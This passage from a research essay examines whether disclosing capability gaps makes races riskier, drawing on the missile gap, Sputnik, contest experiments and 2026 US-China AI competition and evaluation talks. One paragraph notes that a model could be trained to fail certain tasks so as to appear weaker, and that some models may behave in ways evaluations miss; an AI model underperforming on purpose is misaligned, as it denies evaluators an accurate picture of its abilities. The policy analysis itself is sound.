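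One of his reasons was that the satellites had revealed the Soviet Union's current capability but not how fast it would grow. He wrote that the number of Soviet ICBMs in the mid-1960s depended on decisions that Soviet leaders might not have made yet. If the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true, each side would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964. But in October 1963, intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have only 205 to 235 launchers by then, according to an estimate published by the Office of the Historian. Because the United States had planned to avoid falling behind in the worst case, it would have roughly four times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union if that estimate was right.

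Uncertainty about pace can't be the whole explanation, because McNamara also wrote that the United States would discover any larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. He wanted enough missiles left after a surprise attack to strike back at Soviet bases and still hold some in reserve. The number he wanted therefore depended on the number of targets as well as the number of Soviet missiles.

Politics mattered too. Naftali said that when Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk being behind in four years' time. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minuteman ICBMs, then 2,000. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000. According to a later official comment in the Office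 of the Historian's collection, the missile numbers stayed constant while the arguments for them changed. The comment also raises the suspicion that McNamara had chosen the smallest force the armed services would accept.

The build-up might have been larger without the satellites. The services wanted 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, nearly twice McNamara's figure, and would have found it easier to get them if people had still believed in the missile gap. But McNamara's stated objection to the extra missiles was that they would destroy few additional targets. The build-up also continued after the gap was disproved. According to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*, McNamara later told senators that the number of warheads in the strategic alert forces had doubled in 24 months.

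The Soviet Union did not resign itself to being behind either. In the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963), American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw their position as inferior and were far from willing to accept it, but found no sign that they were trying to match American numbers. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara put the American force at 1,000 Minuteman launchers, plus 656 on Polaris submarines. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a later American estimate on the document site The Black Vault. Kaplan thought the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet one, but noted that others believe the Soviets would have built up anyway.

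### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. The most prominent public statement of this was his 21 October speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack, American forces could do damage "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first", according to excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. He also announced that the United States was speeding up its missile programmes, so the speech gave information about pace as well as capability.

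Gilpatric said in 1986 that the speech had two purposes. The first was to deter Khrushchev, who was threatening Western access to West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany. The second was to persuade America's allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

Naftali argues that the American disclosure helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but now he learned that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so in public, which ended his bluff. According to Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the United States would now play the Soviet game of using military strength to extract concessions. He put pressure on the United States around the world instead of backing off while his new missiles were in development, and in 1962 he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba.

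Kennedy and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it for this message. A private message would have humiliated Khrushchev less, which matters if he could tolerate inferiority more easily while it remained unofficial. But it would not have persuaded America's allies, and he could have kept bluffing everyone else.

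Historians disagree about why Khrushchev sent the missiles. Notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting on 21 May 1962 list the proposal under assistance to Cuba, where an invasion backed by the United States had failed a year earlier. Zelikow (2018) thinks the main purpose was to win the dispute over Berlin. The Soviet government expected to finish installing the missiles in November 1962, and it was threatening to settle the status of West Berlin that same month. No document records Khrushchev connecting the two plans, and Don Munton and David Welch consider Berlin by far the least plausible motive. Naftali and his co-author Aleksandr Fursenko think Khrushchev first saw the missiles as a solution to many problems and that Berlin became more important later.

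Zelikow's account gives publicity about the American lead an important role, although it does not mention Gilpatric. The West could not defend West Berlin with conventional forces, so it relied on the threat of nuclear war, which was more believable if the United States was far stronger. The Kennedy administration encouraged a magazine story about American nuclear superiority and readiness to escalate over Berlin, and in May 1962 the story infuriated Khrushchev. The following week, by his own account, he thought of sending missiles to Cuba.

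If Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba, Gilpatric's speech explains much less. Seven months also passed between the speech and the decision. The speech is a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence does not show that the crisis would have been avoided without it.

Leaving the bluff in place was also dangerous. While Americans believed in the missile gap, Khrushchev could make threats over Berlin from a position of apparent strength. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* adds that the myth increased tensions and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

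### Sputnik

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is stronger evidence that revealing a narrow gap makes the laggard hurry. Each country knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch on 4 October 1957, he gave new priority to Vanguard, a much-delayed satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded at the end of January, less than four months after Sputnik.

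According to Bird and Bird, Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test prompted new science programmes, financial aid for students, and money to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from learning that the gap was narrow, because Americans also learned that a satellite was possible and that a hostile country had a very powerful rocket. That would have alarmed them however close they were to launching their own satellite. The hurry also sped up the race more clearly than it raised the risk of a shared disaster, since a satellite that fails on the launch pad does little harm to other countries.

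Sputnik also helped create the missile gap. Its rocket was a version of the new Soviet ICBM, and within weeks American intelligence agencies were asking whether the Soviet missile effort was already a crash programme. The launch accurately showed that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but many Americans took it as evidence that the country would soon have hundreds of them.

### South Africa's secret bombs

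South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from the 1970s, finished its first in 1979 and had six by 1990. It later dismantled them all. It put secrecy ahead of speed. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but the full extent of the programme remained secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped to avoid a race, because rivals did not know how far South Africa had got.

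It is hard to say who would have raced South Africa had its arsenal been known. Its neighbours had no realistic way to build nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, so six simple fission bombs gave them no reason to hurry. Secrecy may well have protected South Africa from harsher sanctions or an attack, but that is a different benefit from preventing a race.

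South Africa's nuclear programme was not completely hidden either. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test. This partial discovery led to diplomacy, and neither superpower started to race.

### Sorting the cases by gap and secrecy

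Emery-Xu and colleagues order four cases by how much risk the laggard took. Their example of a large, public gap is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa | High risk: ICBM race |
| **Public information** | High risk: space race | Low risk: NPT |

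The pattern matches their theory that revealing capabilities makes distant rivals more careful and close ones less careful. The space race fits best of the four cases. South Africa hardly counts as a case of a small gap, since it was far behind the superpowers and had no other rival in a nuclear race.

The ICBM race supports part of the argument. The United States hurried because it believed it was behind, and the truth would have reassured it. But in the model, states with private information have reasonable beliefs about their rivals, whereas Khrushchev had deliberately misled the Americans. The United States was also the leader rather than the laggard by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

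The events after Gilpatric's speech are a bigger problem for the table. The United States kept building ICBMs, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Both sides knew by then that the gap was large, and by the table's logic this should have made the race less risky.

A defender of the model could reply that it predicts how many precautions states take, which the number of missiles does not measure. McNamara favoured missiles in hardened silos and submarines because they could survive an attack, so a president would not have to fire them early. The United States could therefore have become more careful while building more weapons. This defence is reasonable, but it also makes the earlier build-up, which puts the ICBM race in the high-risk cell, weak evidence for the model.

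Countries' restraint under the NPT may have causes other than a publicly known gap. Countries that join get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and those that try to build a bomb risk retaliation. Either could have discouraged countries such as Argentina and Brazil from building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's decision to build weapons anyway to its high enmity. That may be right, but without a separate measure of enmity, the same explanation could account for any laggard that raced.

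With only one case in each cell, any other difference between the cases could explain the pattern. The space race and the ICBM race also involved the same two countries and grew out of the same Soviet rocket, so they are not really separate evidence.

Like the ICBM race, the Manhattan Project (not in the table) was a case in which a country hurried because it could not see how weak its rival was. These two cases are the best historical support for revealing a wide gap in capabilities. They also suggest revealing it early, before armies, companies and politicians acquire their own reasons to continue the race.

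### What the statistics can add

Larger studies have mostly been about whether arms races lead to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In early work, Lewis Fry Richardson and Michael Wallace found that war was more likely when states armed rapidly. In 1987, Horn found no increase in risk from brief periods of rapid arming. In 1997, Sample found that most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but races involving nuclear build-ups or between bitter rivals were not.

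This correlation doesn't show that arming causes war, because states also arm when they expect war. The exception for nuclear build-ups would make sense if leaders avoid wars that would destroy most of what they are fighting over. But the exception is based on a small number of rivalries, because few countries have had nuclear weapons.

These findings cover how fast states armed and whether they fought, but not how much each side knew about the other. To test the effect of transparency, researchers would need to compare races that were similar except in what the rivals knew. The missile gap comes closest to such a test, because American knowledge changed sharply within a few months while Soviet forces barely changed. But a new president took office and a crisis over Berlin came to a head in the same year, which makes the effect of that knowledge hard to isolate.

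## Evidence from experiments and from recent AI releases

In an experiment, researchers can change what competitors know and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. But the races are short, the prizes are small, and few experiments let players give up safety for speed.

### Players who could see the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2.

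Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round, but it raised the risk that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The table shows what these rules imply a player would earn on average, in tokens, from a race of nine rounds.

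| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | One player chooses Unsafe once and wins | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

If the rival always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once raises a player's earnings by at least two-thirds, whatever the maximum risk. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they do much worse at the two higher risks than if both always chose Safe.

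Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held up. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

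The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. The odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. But this link just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the regression they had planned in advance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler regressions, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. A link appears only in regressions that allow the effect of position to depend on what both players had just done. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely significant result. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything,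 more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

Every player in the experiment saw the opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. No group raced without this information, so the study does not compare transparency with secrecy. Without it, players couldn't copy an opponent's Safe or Unsafe choices, and they might assume the opponent was choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but leave this to future experiments.

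Their theoretical model gives some support to the suggestion. It has four types of player, and when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for everyone to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last choice. Players must see what the opponent did to follow that rule. However, the best-fitting version of the model includes a lot of random behaviour, so it is weak evidence that people follow the rule.

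Also, a setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk. In a race that could end in a shared disaster, a player would have to worry about the rival's Unsafe choices as well. The experiment can't show whether this worry would make people more careful or convince them that their own care was pointless.

### Contests with and without a scoreboard

Other experiments do vary what competitors know, but they measure how hard people compete instead of how safely.

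*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) comes closest to comparing private with public information. The researchers put 96 students into pairs and gave each student ten chances to pay $1 for an "innovation" of random quality. The best innovation won $10. When students saw only their own results, each pair bought 8.5 innovations on average. When a leaderboard also showed the best result so far, the average fell to 7.5.

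The leaderboard mainly made leaders relax. In the final period, if the best score was still fairly low, 20 per cent of leaders bought another innovation, compared with 63 per cent of laggards. Without a leaderboard, the gap was much smaller: 33 per cent of leaders and 42 per cent of laggards whose own scores were similarly low bought one. Hudja and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of four, and the leaderboard again reduced the total, from 18.8 to 14.9.

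Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, found instead that a public leaderboard increased total effort. They ran 44 contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and randomly chose half of them to have a leaderboard. They invited five students to each contest, which lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. The reported averages imply about 39 entries per contest with a leaderboard and 8 without. The best entries were also better with a leaderboard.

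The length of the contests may explain part of the difference. With only ten chances to draw, a player who is behind has little time to beat a high score. Hudja and colleagues' theory predicts that a leaderboard would increase effort if the contest were long enough. The two experiments may also have compared different things. Lemus and Marshall say that the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback. If players could not see even their own scores, their experiment compared no information with public information, which is less relevant to developers that already test their own models.

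Lemus and Marshall also built a model from the records of 57 larger Kaggle competitions. In the model, a leaderboard encourages strong players to stay longer and weak ones to leave earlier. The leaderboard increases effort most when strong players' scores vary a lot, because the lead then changes often and being behind is less discouraging. Competition between AI companies has several strong players, frequent changes of leader and no fixed end. If the comparison holds, public rankings probably speed it up.

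*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports an experiment in which the form of feedback made no clear difference to how much students bid in total. Each of the 180 students bid against one rival in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. The student with the higher total bid won, but both paid what they had bid. After the first stage, students learned one of four things: the rival's exact bid, whether it had reached 5 dirhams, whether it had reached 10, or only who was ahead. Under each form of feedback, the two students' combined bids exceeded the prize by 7 to 9 per cent on average.

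The size of the gap mattered more. When students knew each other's exact bids, the paper's regressions imply that a student who had bid nothing would give up 48 per cent of the time if the rival led by 10 dirhams, and 18 per cent if the two were level. A student leading by 10 dirhams would stop bidding only about 15 per cent of the time. All four kinds of feedback told students something about their rival, so this experiment does not test complete secrecy either.

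Earlier results are similarly mixed. Hudja and colleagues describe one experiment in which withholding information led to better innovations, because players who learned that nobody had succeeded doubted that success was possible. In two other experiments, feedback changed when people worked hard, or who worked hard, but not the total amount of effort.

Patent-race experiments have mostly studied how people respond to a gap between competitors. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory that the leader will invest more than its rival and pull further ahead. In the experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a wider gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) gave players full information about the race. Effort was highest when players were level and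 lowest among followers.

Kassab and Xie's result fits the idea that a narrow gap makes a race more intense, but in Zizzo's experiment the gap mostly did not affect investment as the theory predicted. Followers worked less than leaders in Kassab and Xie's experiment but more than leaders in Hudja and colleagues' leaderboard contests. A likely reason is that a single lucky draw could put a follower in front in those contests, while a patent race requires steady progress. If so, whether a known gap discourages a follower depends on how quickly the follower could close it.

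Kassab and Xie also found that players invested more after gaining knowledge from their rival, so shared discoveries will not necessarily slow a race. This does not contradict Gan's prediction that immediate publication would slow one, because the laboratories Gan describes share every advance at once and face a common danger.

Effort in these contests corresponds more closely to the speed of AI development than to its safety. To study safety, researchers could repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's race and vary what players see. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), subjects saw how much evidence their peers had gathered, how well their peers had scored, both, or neither. The same four conditions in an AI race game could separate the effect of seeing a rival's position from that of seeing how careful the rival is.

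### DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI releases involve real stakes but have no comparison group. A developer that speeds up after a rival's announcement may be responding to it, or may have planned to speed up anyway. It may also speed up without dropping any tests.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than similar American ones. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), R1 upended stock markets around the world by showing that Chinese models could challenge the American lead. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) reports that some experts had put that lead at three years or more in late 2022, and calls R1 the most notable sign that it had shrunk to months.

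The market reaction is good evidence that the release surprised investors, but it does not show that American developers changed their plans, let alone cut their safety work. R1 also showed both that a Chinese company was close behind and that a good model could be cheap. A developer with no fear of losing might still copy the cheaper methods. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what American developers had planned before January 2025 and which projects they then changed. Cheaper training in all projects would suggest a response to the news about cost, while earlier release dates would suggest a response to how close the Chinese company was.

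When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the vulnerabilities that the model had found. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. Ding points out that this programme had been running since February, so the expansion may not have been a response to Anthropic's announcement. Ding thinks public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

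Anthropic also published a summary of the model's benchmark results with the warning. Even if OpenAI reacted, it may have reacted to those results rather than to what the warning implied about Anthropic's progress. So the episode does not cleanly test Ding's model, in which a warning reveals a danger but no benchmark results.

It is also unclear whether the expansion made anyone less safe. Giving more defenders access to a capable model could help them find and fix vulnerabilities, but it could also make it easier for attackers to get access. OpenAI's plans from early April would show whether it had already decided to expand the programme. Its records of applicant checks before and after the announcement would show whether it had become less careful.

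### Rumours about a mathematics problem

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had started one of its projects partly because of a rumour about a rival, so the cause is much clearer than in the other cases. The project concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under these equations was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

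According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It then set a new internal model to work on all those still open. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

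The rumour overstated what the rivals had done. OpenAI later realised that it concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned which problem they had solved only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement. Like the Manhattan Project's scientists, OpenAI had hurried partly because it overestimated the competition.

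OpenAI also says it started because its new model had suddenly become much better. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only days or weeks. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after learning of the pair's work, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied their work had influenced the proof. If Buckmaster is right, the rumour redirected an existing project. Dated instructions to the agents, and records of how much computing power OpenAI had given the problem before 1 September, could settle the dispute.

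OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, before the rumour, so the rumour affected how the company used the model rather than whether it built it. This is evidence that news about a rival can speed up a demonstration of AI's abilities, but weaker evidence that it speeds up the development of those abilities.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the hurry weakened safety. The company says it kept the same safeguards as in all its frontier model evaluations, including monitoring and isolating the agents. Monitoring logs could confirm this, and company records could show whether the project took computing power away from safety research. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would use what it learned from the model to guide and pace further advances.

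However, speed still carries risk even when laboratories keep their safeguards. In Gan's scenario, requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, while coordinating their pace lowers it to about 4 per cent. Gan applies the same reasoning to a voluntary agreement between American developers, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. The audits could reduce risk, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

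### The narrowing gap between the United States and China

In July 2026, new models from two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, seemed to cut the American lead from months to weeks. Chow reports that this surprised many people in Washington and left them with three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. All three concern competition with China, but answering them doesn't require American developers to do less safety testing.

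In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected calls to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI. In the race models' terms, this is very high enmity.

Bessent's statement came less than two months after the Chinese releases, but they may not have caused it. Axios notes that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding AI regulation, so he might have said much the same if the gap had stayed wide. He also spoke while people at leading American AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to continue at full speed for much longer.

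Bessent's reason concerned China's future pace more than its current capability. Test scores showing China well behind would not resolve that concern, because China could still catch up if it never paused. Evidence that China would stop if the United States did, and that each could check on the other, would address the concern directly. His statement therefore fits the models of pacing better than those in which states react only to the gap in capability.

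Changes in the gap provide a rough test of how much it affects policy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, but ABC News reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. If the gap drives American policy, officials should have become more willing to slow down as their country's lead recovered. Bessent's remarks suggest that they had not. But one official's remarks are weak evidence, and a government may reasonably doubt that a lead will last if it can change within weeks. Minutes of policy meetings, or a series of decisions made as the rankings changed, would be better evidence.

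Chinese officials also responded to what they knew of American models. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons. ABC News adds that Chinese leaders want to speed up AI development and become self-reliant, but also to control AI's risks and establish international rules. Knowing what American models can do may have strengthened both wishes, but it is hard to say how much, because American restrictions on advanced chips had already given China a strong reason to seek self-reliance.

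American developers also watch the gaps between one another, not only the gap with China. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, blamed a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Even convincing evidence that China was far behind would not end that race.

### Separating haste from carelessness

Outsiders can learn little from a release date alone about why a developer hurried or what it gave up. A developer might plan 60 more days of training and 30 days of safety testing, then release its model 20 days early after a rival announces a surprisingly good one. Outsiders would see the same release date whether the developer cut training to 40 days and kept all 30 days of testing, or kept all 60 days of training and cut testing to 10.

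An outside evaluator could tell these apart by holding each developer's testing plans in confidence and comparing them with what the developer did after a rival's announcement. The plans would need to cover how thorough the testing will be as well as how long it will last, because a developer with better tools might test just as thoroughly in less time.

The evaluator would still have to rule out other reasons for the change, such as a training run that finished early. It could do this by comparing projects within the same company. For instance, a developer reacting to a rival's cybersecurity announcement should change its plans for cybersecurity models more than its plans for medical ones. If it brings both forward by the same amount, the cause is probably something else.

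## What shared evaluation results would tell the leader and the laggard

Developers can see their rivals' released models but not their testing plans. The United States and China already know a good deal about each other's capabilities, so exchanging evaluation scores would matter only for the new information it gave them.

### What each side already knows

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. American officials can therefore test these models without China's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, though still behind the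 leading American ones.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table compares some of its results with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, non-public questions) | 79% | 46% |
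| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The Chinese model is close behind in mathematics and science but far behind in hacking and on the two tests with non-public questions. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely, although an American agency still chose them.

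CAISI combines the tests by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

A rival can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the difference in ability grows. If the leader gains 50 points a month, a rival eight months behind trails by 400 points, and the leader's odds of solving a task are nine times the rival's. If the leader gains 100 points a month, the same lag is 800 points, and the leader's odds are 81 times the rival's.

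Estimates of the gap also depend on who measures it and what they measure. In July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had seemed to cut the American lead to weeks, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. These public scores are close to the 40 and 70 in the opening example.

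Later estimates vary just as much. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. A small percentage gap is compatible with a long lag, since the same evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind showed it trailing by only three points in mathematics.

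The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its companies extracted from American models. A developer can do this by distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. If the committee is right, Chinese scores overstate how fast the country's laboratories could advance alone, which is what capability means in the race models.

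China's government does not seem to have published a comparable series of evaluations of American models. Chinese developers that distil American models must have questioned them at length, but they cannot run those models on their own computers, remove the safeguards, or test models that American companies keep for internal use. The United States would therefore learn little from an exchange covering only released models, and China would learn mainly how capable American models are without their safeguards.

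### The talks in 2026

The two governments were already talking about AI in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues mention a meeting in Geneva that May and an agreement in November to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Chow reports that the governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but announced few details.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out American limits on chip exports. China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced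 a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the countries to share "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to sharing test results, and the governments' public statements do not mention exchanging scores. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

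Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC competition would not affect this agreement, but that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

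Some former American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that Chu also asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

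Chinese officials have reasons for suspicion beyond such remarks. The CNAS report recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, and that Washington coordinate a response with its allies. In their introduction to the translation on 虎嗅网, a Chinese magazine's editors describe such claims about threats as a way to lobby for suppressing China. The Chinese government may see things differently, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that a high score would be used to argue for tighter controls, and that a low one would show the controls were working.

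### What a score leaves out

If the governments overcame these suspicions and exchanged scores, each would first have to ask which model had produced them. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap compares publicly released models. If American companies use a model internally for six months before release and Chinese companies for two, the real gap is 12 months. Neither government could correct for this without knowing how long the other's companies wait.

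Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. CAISI says its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in its instructions to the model, the supporting software and the limit on how much text the model can process. The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that breaks into a system on 10 per cent of its attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker may be able to keep trying, so a score based on one attempt could greatly understate the danger.

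A government might also want to mislead. It could seem weak by submitting a model trained to fail certain tasks or by running the tests with little effort, or seem strong by training the model on the test questions. Testers who have the weights can look for hidden abilities by retraining the model, but a country that keeps its best models secret is unlikely to hand over their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that even Chinese models with open weights may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

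A score also doesn't show how much computing power a country has. Two countries with equally good models are not equally strong if one can run ten times as many copies. The country with more computing power could also do more research and might soon have the better model.

Estimating capability from computing power instead may mislead, although data centres are easier to see than algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored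 ones may soon be enough to build dangerous models. Another user replies that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Measuring pace without revealing rank

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

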